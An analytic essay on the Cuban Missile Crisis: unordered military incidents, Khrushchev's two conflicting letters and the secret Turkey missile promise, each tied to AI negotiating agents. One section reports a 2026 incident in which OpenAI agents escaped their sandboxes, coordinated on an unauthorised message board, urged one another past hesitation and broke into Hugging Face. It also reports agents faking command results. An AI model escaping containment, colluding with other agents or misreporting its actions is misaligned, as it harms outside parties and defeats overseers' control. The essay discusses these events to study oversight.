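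The incidents had little effect on the terms. On 25 October, two days before the first of them, the Presidium had backed trading the missiles in Cuba for a promise not to invade the island, and Khrushchev had hinted at this trade to Kennedy on the 26th. The one big change after the shooting was that Khrushchev stopped publicly demanding the removal of the missiles in Turkey. He told Novotný that the situation was too serious to wait while Kennedy consulted NATO. His explanation isn't good evidence that the shooting made him drop the demand, because Robert Kennedy had secretly promised that those missiles would be removed, and Khrushchev was keeping that promise secret from his guests.

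They had more effect on the timing. Khrushchev said that he had to act so quickly that he answered Kennedy by radio, because Castro had warned him that the Americans were about to attack and he "could not be certain" that they wouldn't. The fear he described was of an attack ordered by Kennedy. Plokhy's explanation, that Khrushchev was alarmed by his own missile crews, fits the order of events, since he had Malinovsky's note on the day he gave way. Nothing Khrushchev said to Novotný supports this explanation, but he had good reason to hide such alarm from an ally, so his silence doesn't refute it either.

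The incidents probably brought the settlement forward by a day or so, mainly by making an American attack look closer. By settling quickly, Khrushchev lost a chance at better terms. Kennedy had a public trade of the Cuban and Turkish missiles in reserve, through Rusk and Cordier, but Khrushchev settled before Kennedy needed to use it.

### Agents that command other agents

OpenAI trains some of its AI agents to hand parts of a task to other agents. An agent negotiating over a fishing ground for one of the two coastal states might direct twenty others, one for each patrol boat. Like Kennedy, it would then have forces it could not watch all the time. A July 2026 break-in gives some idea of how such forces can behave.

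OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers to thousands of agents. The investigators looked almost only at that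 one week, so their figure may well be too low for the whole episode.

OpenAI took much longer to find out than Khrushchev did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but those in charge do not know about the message board |
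| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI therefore needed nine days to learn that its own agents were attacking another company, or about eight weeks counting from the first sign. Malinovsky's report on the U-2 took about sixteen hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its responsibility only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If the two companies had been in a dispute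 that week, OpenAI's negotiator could have denied the attack in good faith, and Hugging Face would have had good reason to call the denial a lie.

No agent commanded the others, but they took instructions from each other. When one told the rest to hold off while it prepared its next step, they waited. Some gave up their own tests for the sake of the group. One agent hesitated because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

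On B-59, by contrast, Arkhipov could calm Savitsky because he was a different person and, in Plokhy's version, was standing where he could see the American signal. Most of the agents in July were copies of one model, and a rule that two agents must approve an attack adds little safety if both are the same model reading the same messages.

### When fear would make an AI agent settle

Suppose the agent that bargains over the fishing ground expects another day of talks to improve its terms by *g* on average. On any day there is a probability *p* that one of its boats starts a fight nobody ordered, which would cost its government *L*. The agent counts a share *w* of that cost as its own. It should settle today if

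$$g < p\,w\,L$$

With twenty boats that each have a 0.1% chance of an incident on any day, *p* is about 2%. If a fight costs 10 million dollars and the agent counts the full cost, a day's delay costs 200,000 dollars on average. An agent that expects to gain only 100,000 dollars by holding out another day should settle.

Both *p* and *w* have to be large enough, and either can easily be zero. If the agent assumes that its boats always follow orders, *p* is zero and it has no reason to hurry. If its government rewards it only for the size of the fishing ground it wins, *w* is zero, and it will keep bargaining calmly while the boats circle each other. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need to be rewarded for avoiding disaster, because a nuclear war would have destroyed what they cared about. An AI agent will count the disaster as its own loss only if its developers or its principal have made it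 do so, and a firm that trains an agent on the prices it obtains has not done this.

Estimating *p* is also difficult. The agent could count past incidents, which works if the boats fail independently. But if all twenty run the same model, one unusual situation could make them all fail at once. If this has a 0.1% chance of happening on any day and would cost 200 million, the expected loss is still 200,000 a day. Yet there is about a 90% chance that a hundred days will pass without an incident, and the agent will conclude that its boats are reliable.

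A commanding agent also cannot take its subordinates' reports on trust. Greenblatt writes that more than 7% of the investigators' transcripts contained faked results, where an agent seemed to run one command and actually ran another. The fakes they saw were easily spotted tests, and the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Even so, a commanding agent would need records that its subordinates could not alter.

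Fear does not always lead to a settlement, because an agent may be able to reduce the risk in other ways. It can call half its boats back to harbour, which halves *p* if they fail independently. Malinovsky did something similar when he grounded the fighters, and after the break-in OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. The agent will settle only if it would lose less by conceding than by pulling back. Both sides were afraid in 1962, but if only one agent is frightened and the other knows it, the other can wait for better terms.

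An AI negotiator should also allow for disobedience on the other side, which neither leader did. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the other government has decided to escalate. A government that has decided to do so fires on a boat on any given day with a probability of 50%. If it has not, one of its subordinates may still fire, with a probability of 5%. After one shot, the probability that the government has decided to escalate is

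$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%$$

An agent that assumes perfect obedience would put the chance that the shot was ordered at 100% and probably shoot back. For an agent that allows for disobedience, a second shot the next day raises the chance to about 92%, so an opponent can't keep attacking for long and call it an accident. It would help if the other side apologised at once, as the American ship did to B-59, and stopped the boat that had fired. But it can only do that if it knows what its boat has done, and in July 2026 finding out would have taken nine days.

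## Two conflicting letters and the choice of which to answer

It can be as hard to tell who decided what a letter says as who ordered a shot. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy privately on Friday 26 October and publicly on Saturday 27 October, with different terms each time. Kennedy's advisers spent much of Saturday arguing about which letter to answer, and several suspected that somebody in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev between the two letters.

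### What Khrushchev offered

A messenger delivered the Friday letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time. According to a note printed with the text in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the State Department passed a translation to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, more than eleven hours later. The Saturday letter reached Washington much faster because Moscow broadcast it on the radio. Kennedy learned of it from a news report during that morning's ExComm meeting, before he had the letter itself.

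The Friday letter, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), is long and emotional. Khrushchev recalled the two wars he had lived through and compared the crisis to a knotted rope that the two leaders were pulling tighter, until neither would be able to untie it. He wrote that if Kennedy promised not to attack Cuba and called back the US fleet, "the question of armaments would disappear". His actual proposal was narrower, and he never wrote that he would remove the missiles. *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962) is far more exact.

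| | Friday letter | Saturday letter |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Private | Public, with a copy to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general |
| Soviet offer | Send no more weapons to Cuba; Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there | Remove the weapons that the Americans called offensive; promise not to invade Turkey |
| Soviet demand | A promise not to invade Cuba or support an invasion | The same promise, and removal of the US missiles in Turkey |
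| Inspection | None mentioned | On the spot in Cuba and Turkey, if both governments agreed |
| Time limit | None | Two or three weeks, or a month at most |

### Why the price rose overnight

Bundy told ExComm there must have been "an overruling in Moscow". Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought Khrushchev had written the Friday letter himself and sent it without clearing it with his colleagues.

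The Soviet notes suggest otherwise. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Khrushchev told the Presidium on 27 October that he did not expect the Americans to invade, though he could not be certain. He thought they had meant to settle accounts with Cuba but had since reconsidered. He said the conflict would not end unless Moscow satisfied them over the missiles, but if they gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan in return, the Soviet Union would "end up victorious". His colleagues all supported him. He then dictated the letter, leaving out the demand about Pakistan, and the Presidium ordered it broadcast.

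So Khrushchev himself had increased his demands, apparently because he was less afraid of an invasion. Vice President Lyndon Johnson's guess was the closest in Washington. He wondered whether somebody had forced Khrushchev to ask for more, or whether Khrushchev was just trying his luck, knowing he could go back to his original position. Thompson thought Moscow might have believed that Washington was hinting at a trade of Cuban for Turkish missiles, because the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed one on 25 October and the Austrian foreign minister had also raised the idea. That is possible, but the notes of the meeting mention neither Lippmann nor the minister.

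### The argument in ExComm

*October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987), edited from Bundy's transcripts of Saturday's taped meetings, shows Kennedy almost alone in taking the public offer seriously. He said that to anyone at the United Nations, "or any other rational man", it would look like a very fair trade. The United States had tried to take its missiles out of Turkey the year before, because they had little military use. If he refused the trade and bombed Cuba, the Soviets might seize West Berlin or attack Turkey, and the allies who now opposed the trade would say he should have accepted it.

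Bundy answered that neutral countries might find the trade fair, but the NATO allies would see the United States selling out Turkey to protect itself. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, reported that the idea was "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. He wanted to settle Cuba first and talk about anything else later.

Kennedy looked for a way to avoid both accepting and refusing the trade. He proposed saying that he would be glad to discuss Turkey as soon as work on the Cuban missile sites stopped. He did not expect Khrushchev to agree, but a refusal would make the Soviets look unreasonable. Some of his advisers thought even this came too close to offering the trade.

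Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel and speechwriter, suggested answering the Friday letter privately and putting off the Saturday one for a day or two. If Khrushchev accepted, NATO would never have to quarrel over Turkey. Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev could remove the missiles without a concession on Turkey now that he had publicly asked for one. Thompson disagreed. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. Robert Kennedy then argued for telling Khrushchev simply that he had made an offer and the United States accepted it. The president agreed to try but still expected Khrushchev to raise Turkey again.

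The Friday letter did not clearly contain an offer. McNamara reread it and told the others that it was "twelve pages of fluff" and did not mention removing the missiles. Robert Kennedy seems to have confused parts of the two letters. At one point he credited Khrushchev with offering a simple exchange of the missiles for a promise not to invade, and also with proposing inspection, which was only in the Saturday letter.

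### Go-betweens without authority

ExComm read the Friday letter as an offer partly because of a lunch that day between Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB station chief in Washington, and the ABC reporter John Scali. Before the crisis, the Kennedys had often sent private messages to Khrushchev through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. Robert Kennedy had met him dozens of times since the spring of 1961. Early in October 1962, Bolshakov passed on an assurance that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. He probably believed it, but the photographs taken on 14 October showed it was false and destroyed his credibility as a channel.

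On 26 October another channel seemed to open when John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station, who used the name Fomin. *Using KGB Documents* (Fursenko and Naftali, 1995) compares what each man reported afterwards. Scali told the State Department that a haggard Feklisov had asked his opinion of a three-part deal. The Soviets would dismantle the missile bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade. Rusk took this as the first concrete offer from Moscow. That evening he sent Scali back to say that the American government saw real possibilities in it.

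Feklisov's cable to Moscow nearly reverses the roles, describing a frightened Scali who wondered aloud why Castro could not offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack. Feklisov did not treat this as a formal offer until Scali came back in the evening claiming to speak for the highest authority. The disagreement continued after the crisis, and Feklisov's child told the Russian International Affairs Council that Scali had presented the American terms. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men may have been reviving a formula that U Thant and others had been suggesting since 24 October, and they doubt that anyone will establish who raised it first.

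Whoever made the proposal, Khrushchev had not sent it. Feklisov waited until after the second meeting to report, and his cable reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on Saturday. It then spent four hours in the office of the KGB's chairman, and by the time the foreign ministry received it, Khrushchev's second letter was public. But Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev, so his advisers used the proposal, which nobody in Moscow had approved, to interpret Khrushchev's first letter.

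This did little harm because the proposal happened to be close to what the Presidium had backed on 25 October. If Feklisov and Scali had settled on a different deal, Kennedy might have accepted terms that Khrushchev had never considered.

### What Kennedy accepted

Kennedy's reply listed the key elements of the Friday letter "as I read your letter". The first was that the Soviet Union would remove its weapons from Cuba under UN supervision. Khrushchev had offered removal and inspection on Saturday, not Friday, as part of the trade for the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy combined the Soviet half of the Saturday bargain with the promise Khrushchev had asked for on Friday, and presented the result as Khrushchev's own proposal.

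Kennedy left Turkey out of his reply. He mentioned the second letter only as a suggestion about "other armaments" that he would be willing to discuss with his allies later. He warned that tying Cuba to wider questions of European security would prolong the talks and make the crisis worse. He also left out one of Khrushchev's requests from Friday, that the United States promise not to support an invasion of Cuba by anyone else, such as another landing by exiles. He offered assurances against an invasion and added only that he was confident other countries in the Americas would do the same.

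President Kennedy was open with the Soviets about which letter he was answering. That evening, his brother Robert told Dobrynin that the Friday letter and the president's reply were a suitable basis for a settlement. Dobrynin immediately asked about Turkey, as the president had predicted, and Robert Kennedy privately assured him that the missiles there would be removed.

### The legend of the Trollope ploy

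The "Trollope ploy" was Kennedy's supposed trick of accepting the offer he preferred and ignoring the other. The name comes from a novel by the Victorian writer Anthony Trollope, in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. According to HNN's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*, an essay by the historian Sheldon Stern, the story first appeared less than two weeks after the crisis. The journalists Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, relying on leaks from the Kennedy brothers, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Robert Kennedy had thought of the ploy. Arthur Schlesinger repeated this in 1965, and Robert Kennedy took the credit in *Thirteen Days*, his posthumous 1969 memoir. Others have credited Thompson or Bundy. On the tape, Bundy suggested a reply to "your interesting proposals of last night" within minutes of the news about the second letter.

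Stern argues from the tapes that the ploy is a myth and the administration invented it to hide the agreement on Turkey. Hours after Khrushchev gave way, Kennedy telephoned three former presidents and told them that he had refused the Turkish trade and that Khrushchev had returned to his earlier terms. Eisenhower asked whether there were any other conditions, and Kennedy said there were none except the promise not to invade. Sorensen, who edited *Thirteen Days*, helped preserve the story. At a conference in 1989, he confessed to cutting from the book a "very explicit" statement in Robert Kennedy's diary that the Turkish missiles were part of the deal. The National Security Archive has published his remarks.

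The tapes also show that Kennedy never had much faith in the ploy. When Rusk read out a draft that put Turkey aside, Kennedy asked whether it was really a rejection of the Soviet proposal. Stern thinks Kennedy agreed to his advisers' letter largely to placate them, while he arranged a private answer on Turkey and a fallback through Cordier. Blight, who edited the 1987 transcript, still describes Kennedy as approving the ploy but agrees that he seems never to have quite believed in it.

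Stern is right that Kennedy did not ignore the second letter, since he mentioned it in writing and answered its main demand in private. But "myth" is too strong if it means that the choice of letter made no difference. The published settlement followed the terms the advisers had wanted, and NATO never had to vote on Turkey. On 25 October the Presidium had been ready to give up the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba, so Thompson may have been right that Khrushchev would have settled for that alone.

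### Selective acceptance

Selective acceptance means accepting one of the other side's offers, or part of one, and leaving the rest unanswered or postponing it. It differs from misreading, which is an honest mistake about what the other side offered, and from a counter-offer, in which the replier openly proposes his own terms. It also differs from what the heroine of Trollope's novel does, since she pretends there was an offer when there was none.

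Kennedy's reply was partly a selective acceptance, since he chose between two real letters, but he also added removal and inspection to the one he chose. A contract lawyer would probably call this a counter-offer, because an acceptance normally has to match the offer. The lawyer might also object that Khrushchev had replaced his Friday proposal on Saturday, leaving nothing to accept. But no court would rule on this, so the reply's success depended on whether Khrushchev would rather return to the Friday terms than keep asking for more.

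The dispute between the software supplier and the hospital group shows when the method works. Suppose the supplier's agent privately offers on Friday to settle for 60,000 dollars, and on Saturday posts a demand for 75,000 on its customer website. The hospital group's agent replies, "We accept your offer of 60,000." The supplier could hold out for 75,000 and get it with probability *q*. If that fails, the contract ends and the supplier recovers 25,000 on average in court. It should take the 60,000 if

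$$60{,}000 > 75{,}000\,q + 25{,}000\,(1-q)$$

which is true when *q* is below 70%. The hospital group doesn't know *q*, but the Friday message tells it something useful. On Friday, the supplier preferred 60,000 dollars to having no deal. Unless its position has improved overnight, it probably still does.

Khrushchev asked for more on Saturday because he thought his position had improved. By Sunday he was afraid of an attack again. If he had been calmer when Kennedy's reply arrived, he might well have answered, as Kennedy expected, that he would be glad to settle Cuba once they had settled Turkey.

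### Which message speaks for an AI agent's principal

Before it replies, the hospital group's agent has to find out whether both messages really came from the supplier, whether the sender had authority to make the offer, and whether the offer is still open. Feklisov really was a senior Soviet official, but he had no authority to offer anything. Khrushchev had that authority, but it was doubtful whether the offer in his Friday letter was still open.

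A digital signature proves only that the holder of a particular key sent a message, so the sender's authority needs a separate record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides that record for shopping through signed mandates. If a shopper wants her agent to buy something while she is away, she signs a statement of what it may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. If she is present, she signs the exact basket and price. The shop can then check that the agent is not exceeding its instructions.

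This works less well for bargaining, because a mandate can reveal the principal's limit. If the supplier's agent shows a mandate to settle for anything above 55,000 dollars, the hospital group will offer 55,001. The supplier could instead keep the limit on its own server and have the server sign each offer, including its amount, its expiry time, and which earlier offer it replaced. The hospital group would learn that the 60,000-dollar offer was genuine but not how much lower the supplier would go.

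Such a system would have made things harder for Kennedy. According to Stern, the Soviet ambassador to the UN told U Thant on Saturday that the Friday letter was meant to reduce tension and that the Saturday letter contained the substantive proposal. Kennedy's advisers heard this that afternoon and answered the Friday letter anyway. If the Soviets had sent a signed notice that the Saturday letter replaced the Friday one, Kennedy could still have proposed the same terms, but they would have been American terms, and Khrushchev would have found it harder to present them as his own idea.

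Strict rules would also stop agents from exploring possible deals. A billing agent that may send only signed offers cannot ask, "What if we split the difference and extended the contract?" unless its firm has already agreed to do that. The two sides could allow unsigned messages that both understand are not binding, like a chat between two officials over lunch. But a program, unlike Feklisov, has no career to lose if it goes too far. It could suggest forty different prices in a minute and work out the hospital group's limit from the replies. So the hospital group might answer only a few suggestions a day, or none until the supplier had signed something.

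Vagueness also causes problems after a deal. A later American memorandum, published by the State Department, describes the understanding over Cuba as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Two governments with embassies and spies can tolerate that for years, but software deciding whether to release a payment needs the exact terms its principal agreed to.

A principal cannot avoid responsibility just by giving its agent no mandate. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, but another page on the airline's website said he could not. The airline argued that he should have relied on that page. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay, saying he had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The passenger had in effect received two conflicting letters from one sender, and the tribunal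 let him rely on the more favorable one. Two firms that use expert negotiating software might get less sympathy, since each could easily have asked the other which message was right.

A language model also processes both letters as part of one text, and may blend them, as Robert Kennedy seems to have done, or simply follow the later one. A developer could test this by giving a model pairs of contradictory offers and varying their order, channel and signatures. The letters of 1962 would make a poor test, because the model's training data will include the outcome. The developer should check more than the terms the model obtains, because a model rewarded only for good terms may learn to claim offers that the other side never made, as Trollope's heroine does.

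Kennedy protected himself against this charge by writing "as I read your letter" and spelling out his reading, so that Khrushchev could correct it. AI agents can do the same with almost no extra work. Before any money moves, the hospital group's agent would send back the exact terms it thinks it is accepting, and the supplier's server would sign them or refuse. An honest misreading would then add only one message to the exchange, and a dishonest one would gain nothing.

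## The secret promise to remove the missiles in Turkey

Kennedy's letter of 27 October offered terms for Cuba and left everything else for later. That evening, his brother Robert promised on his behalf that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, but nobody signed the promise. Only nine Americans, including the president, knew about it, and those who outlived him kept it secret until the late 1980s.

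The promise covered fifteen Jupiter missiles, which were poor weapons. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Bernstein, 1980), they took hours to fire, were inaccurate, and had skins so thin that a sniper could disable one with a single bullet. Soviet missiles would probably have destroyed them at the start of a war, so they were useful only for striking first. The Turkish government still wanted them because they were a visible sign of American protection and nobody could launch them without Turkey's approval.

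### The meeting at the Justice Department

After ExComm's meeting ended early that evening, Kennedy talked with eight of its members in his office. Rusk proposed telling Khrushchev that there could be no deal over Turkey, but that the president was determined to remove the missiles and would do so once the crisis was over. The others quickly agreed. Bundy wrote, in recollections reprinted by the National Security Archive, that they also agreed to tell nobody else. Robert Kennedy was to warn the Soviet ambassador that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it.

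Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him half an hour later. Dobrynin cabled his account of the meeting to Moscow that night, in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962). Robert Kennedy wrote his three days later, in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Kennedy, 1962).

| | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
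|---|---|---|
| Time limit | An answer on Sunday if possible; "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day; not an ultimatum, "just a statement of fact" |
| If the missiles stayed in Cuba | The US might in the end bomb the bases, the Soviet Union would respond in Europe, and millions would die | The US would remove them, and there would be dead Americans and dead Russians |
| US offer on Cuba | No invasion, and an end to the quarantine | No invasion from American soil, if Cuba and the communists stopped subversion in Latin America |
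| Turkey | The president saw no insurmountable difficulty but needed four to five months | No deal was possible, but he was sure that things would work out in four or five months |
| Secrecy | Only two or three people in Washington knew, besides the brothers | Not mentioned |

Dobrynin's cable and Robert Kennedy's memorandum both record that Dobrynin raised Turkey and that Kennedy mentioned four or five months. They differ on whether Kennedy offered anything. According to the cable, he said the president was ready to come to terms with Khrushchev, but that announcing the missiles' withdrawal now would split NATO, which had formally approved them. According to the memorandum, Kennedy refused a deal and then made a hopeful prediction, which somebody later crossed out by hand.

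Dobrynin's version is more reliable than Robert Kennedy's. Dobrynin wrote his within hours, for people who were about to act on it. Robert Kennedy wrote his on the day he refused to keep a letter that described the trade. He addressed it to Rusk, who had thought of the assurance himself and did not need to be told that there was no deal, so Robert Kennedy was probably writing for anyone who might read the files later. Sorensen also admitted that the diary behind *Thirteen Days* was explicit about the trade, which supports Dobrynin's version.

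Rusk recalled telephoning Robert Kennedy to stress that he should pass on the news about Turkey only as information. Kennedy replied that Dobrynin was already with him and that they had discussed it. Kennedy later said Dobrynin had called the news "very important information".

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published the cable in English in 1994, were struck that Robert Kennedy admitted the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" respond in Europe if the Americans bombed Cuba. Someone trying to make a threat of bombing believable would have played this down, because it made bombing look more dangerous for the United States. Lebow and Stein conclude that he was asking for help in avoiding a war. That seems right, though the admission also fits Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance.

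### The letter Robert Kennedy handed back

Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On 28 October, the day of his public reply, he sent Kennedy a confidential letter. In it, he repeated what Robert Kennedy had said about Turkey, including the timetable of four to five months, and accepted that the president could not discuss it in public. He added that all the proposals in his public reply took into account Kennedy's agreement to resolve the matter of Turkey.

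Dobrynin delivered the letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy kept it overnight, consulted Rusk and Thompson, and gave it back the next afternoon. His and Dobrynin's reports of this second conversation also conflict. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), Robert Kennedy said that the president confirmed the understanding and would carry it out in the time mentioned, but would not put it in a letter, even a confidential one. He said such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his own political career. Dobrynin asked again whether the president confirmed the understanding, and Robert Kennedy said that he did.

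Robert Kennedy told Rusk nearly the opposite. In the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he wrote that he had told Dobrynin the letter was misleading and repeated that there could never be a deal over Turkey. He wrote that Dobrynin had said he understood there was no arrangement. Kennedy warned that the Soviets would not like the president's answer if he had to reply to the letter. When Dobrynin said that Moscow had never intended to publish the correspondence, Kennedy replied that Moscow had also told him it never intended to put missiles in Cuba. Yet even in this memorandum, he expected a satisfactory solution within four or five months.

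Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions. He told Moscow that refusing would weaken the firm statements he had just heard. So Khrushchev had an oral promise, confirmed twice, but no American document to prove it.

### How the secret was kept and how it came out

Kennedy had already told three former presidents that he had refused to trade the missiles. He then helped with the *Saturday Evening Post* article by Alsop and Bartlett, which appeared in early December. They quoted an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938. Stevenson had been the first to urge a missile trade. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), the article presented him as the only adviser who had disagreed with the consensus. Kennedy asked Schlesinger to assure Stevenson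 that the president had never talked to Bartlett about the crisis.

That was false. The historian Gregg Herken concluded that Kennedy had edited a draft and written the line about Munich himself. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (National Security Archive, 2022) sets out the evidence, which is good but indirect because the marked manuscript is gone. In March 1964 Alsop's editor, Clay Blair, asked him for a copy with Kennedy's editing marks, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (National Security Archive, 2022). Blair wanted it to convince readers who refused to believe that the president had said such a thing about Stevenson. Alsop replied that Kennedy's part in the article had to stay secret. He said he had sent Kennedy the manuscript as a Christmas present and it had since been "reduced to ashes". Alsop's son recalled his father saying that Kennedy had added the Munich line in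 his own handwriting. Whoever wrote the line, it was useful to Kennedy, because few readers would suspect him of making a trade when his own side was mocking Stevenson for wanting one.

McNamara and Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal. Several senators, including John Stennis of Mississippi, did not believe them. In 1969, Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* gave the first public sign that anyone had discussed the missiles in Turkey with Dobrynin, though in it he denies a deal. In memoirs published in 1974, Khrushchev stated that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba. He called the promise symbolic, because the missiles were obsolete. Many scholars suspected a trade, but former officials went on denying it, and for years their denials carried more weight than Khrushchev's account.

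The denials collapsed between 1987 and the early 1990s. The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts of the tapes, in which the president weighs a trade. Bundy described the private assurance in a 1988 book but still would not call it a bargain. At the 1989 Moscow conference, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* did not make the deal clear, which prompted Sorensen's confession. Soviet officials released Khrushchev's confidential letter three decades after he wrote it, and the Russian foreign ministry later released Dobrynin's cables.

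### Why secrecy made the trade possible

Kennedy gave up little by making the promise, since he wanted to replace the Jupiters with Polaris submarines, which the Soviet Union could not easily find and destroy. Bernstein rejects the claim in *Thirteen Days* that Kennedy had ordered the Jupiters' removal well before the crisis. If he had, the promise would have given Khrushchev nothing new. Kennedy's own administration had installed the missiles, and they became operational only around July 1962. His directive of 23 August merely asked the Defense Department what it could do to get them out. Without the promise, the missiles might have stayed in Turkey for years, so Khrushchev did gain something from it.

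Kennedy would have lost more from a public trade than from a secret one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he loses 2 points by giving up the Jupiters and another 40 if allies and voters see him trade them away. Khrushchev gains 10 from their removal and another 15 if the world sees that he obtained it.

| | Kennedy | Khrushchev | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret trade | −2 | +10 | +8 |
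| Public trade | −42 | +25 | −17 |

In a secret trade, Khrushchev can give something in return that is worth 5 to each of them, and both come out ahead. Khrushchev would prefer a public trade, but it is worth only 25 to him, so he would not willingly give enough to make up for Kennedy's loss of 42. Kennedy would still accept a public trade if the alternative were war, and the fallback he arranged through Cordier suggests he would have.

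In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) applies similar reasoning to threats. Political scientists had long argued that leaders should threaten in public. A leader who backs down from a public threat loses standing with allies or voters, which is called an audience cost, so the other side has more reason to believe him. Kurizaki points out that the leader who receives the threat also has an audience, and loses standing if he is seen to give in.

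Suppose that a government demands an island from its neighbour. The neighbour's leader would lose 20 points by giving up the island, and another 30 if his people saw him give in to a threat. He would lose 45 in a war. If the threat is public, he is certain that the other side will carry it out, so he fights, because he would lose 50 by yielding. If the threat is private, he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other side will attack if he refuses. He would then lose 22.5 on average by refusing and 20 by yielding, so he yields, and the government gets the island without a war even though its threat was less believable. If he would lose 60 in a war, both threats would work.

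More generally, let *a* be the cost of giving way, *h* the extra cost of doing so in public, *W* the cost of war, and *p* the chance that the other side will carry out a private threat. The leader yields to a private threat when $a < pW$ and to a public one when $a + h < W$. The private threat therefore works against more opponents when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+h}$$

which here means 40%. If nobody at home minds the concession, *h* is zero, and a private threat can never do better.

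In practice, private threats may be no less believable than public ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), a statistical study of more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, finds that private statements affected the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, although actions affected them most. The study covers only one crisis, but that crisis involved the same two governments as the Cuban one and some of the same leaders.

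Secrecy protected President Kennedy more than Khrushchev on 27 October. Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin about bombing in private, and the two agreed not to call the warning an ultimatum, so Khrushchev could comply without seeming to have obeyed one. But President Kennedy had demanded on television that the missiles leave Cuba, so Khrushchev had to give way publicly, while Kennedy's concession in Turkey stayed secret. Bernstein reports that critics, himself included, thought this needlessly dangerous, because Khrushchev had to accept a public defeat in exchange for a hedged private promise.

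### Whether the promise settled the crisis

The trade may not have ended the crisis. Fursenko and Naftali, the historians who compared Scali's and Feklisov's reports, argued in a 1997 book based on Soviet records that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw the missiles when Dobrynin's cable reached the Presidium on 28 October. Earlier evidence also supports their account. Three days before, the Presidium had backed giving up the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba, with no mention of Turkey.

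Two Soviet documents seem to suggest that the promise did influence Khrushchev's decision. In *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA* (Gromyko, 1962), Gromyko told Dobrynin to let Robert Kennedy know that his thoughts had met with understanding in Moscow, and that a favourable answer would follow by radio that day. This shows that Khrushchev had the cable before he announced the withdrawal, but not that he had it before he decided. In the second document, a confidential letter, Khrushchev wrote that his public proposals took the promise into account. But he had a reason to write this whether or not it was true, because it implied that he had already done his part of a deal and the Americans still owed him theirs.

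Even if Dobrynin's cable did change Khrushchev's mind, the promise may not have been the reason. The cable also included the warning about bombing and described how upset Robert Kennedy was, which alone could have frightened Khrushchev into answering quickly.

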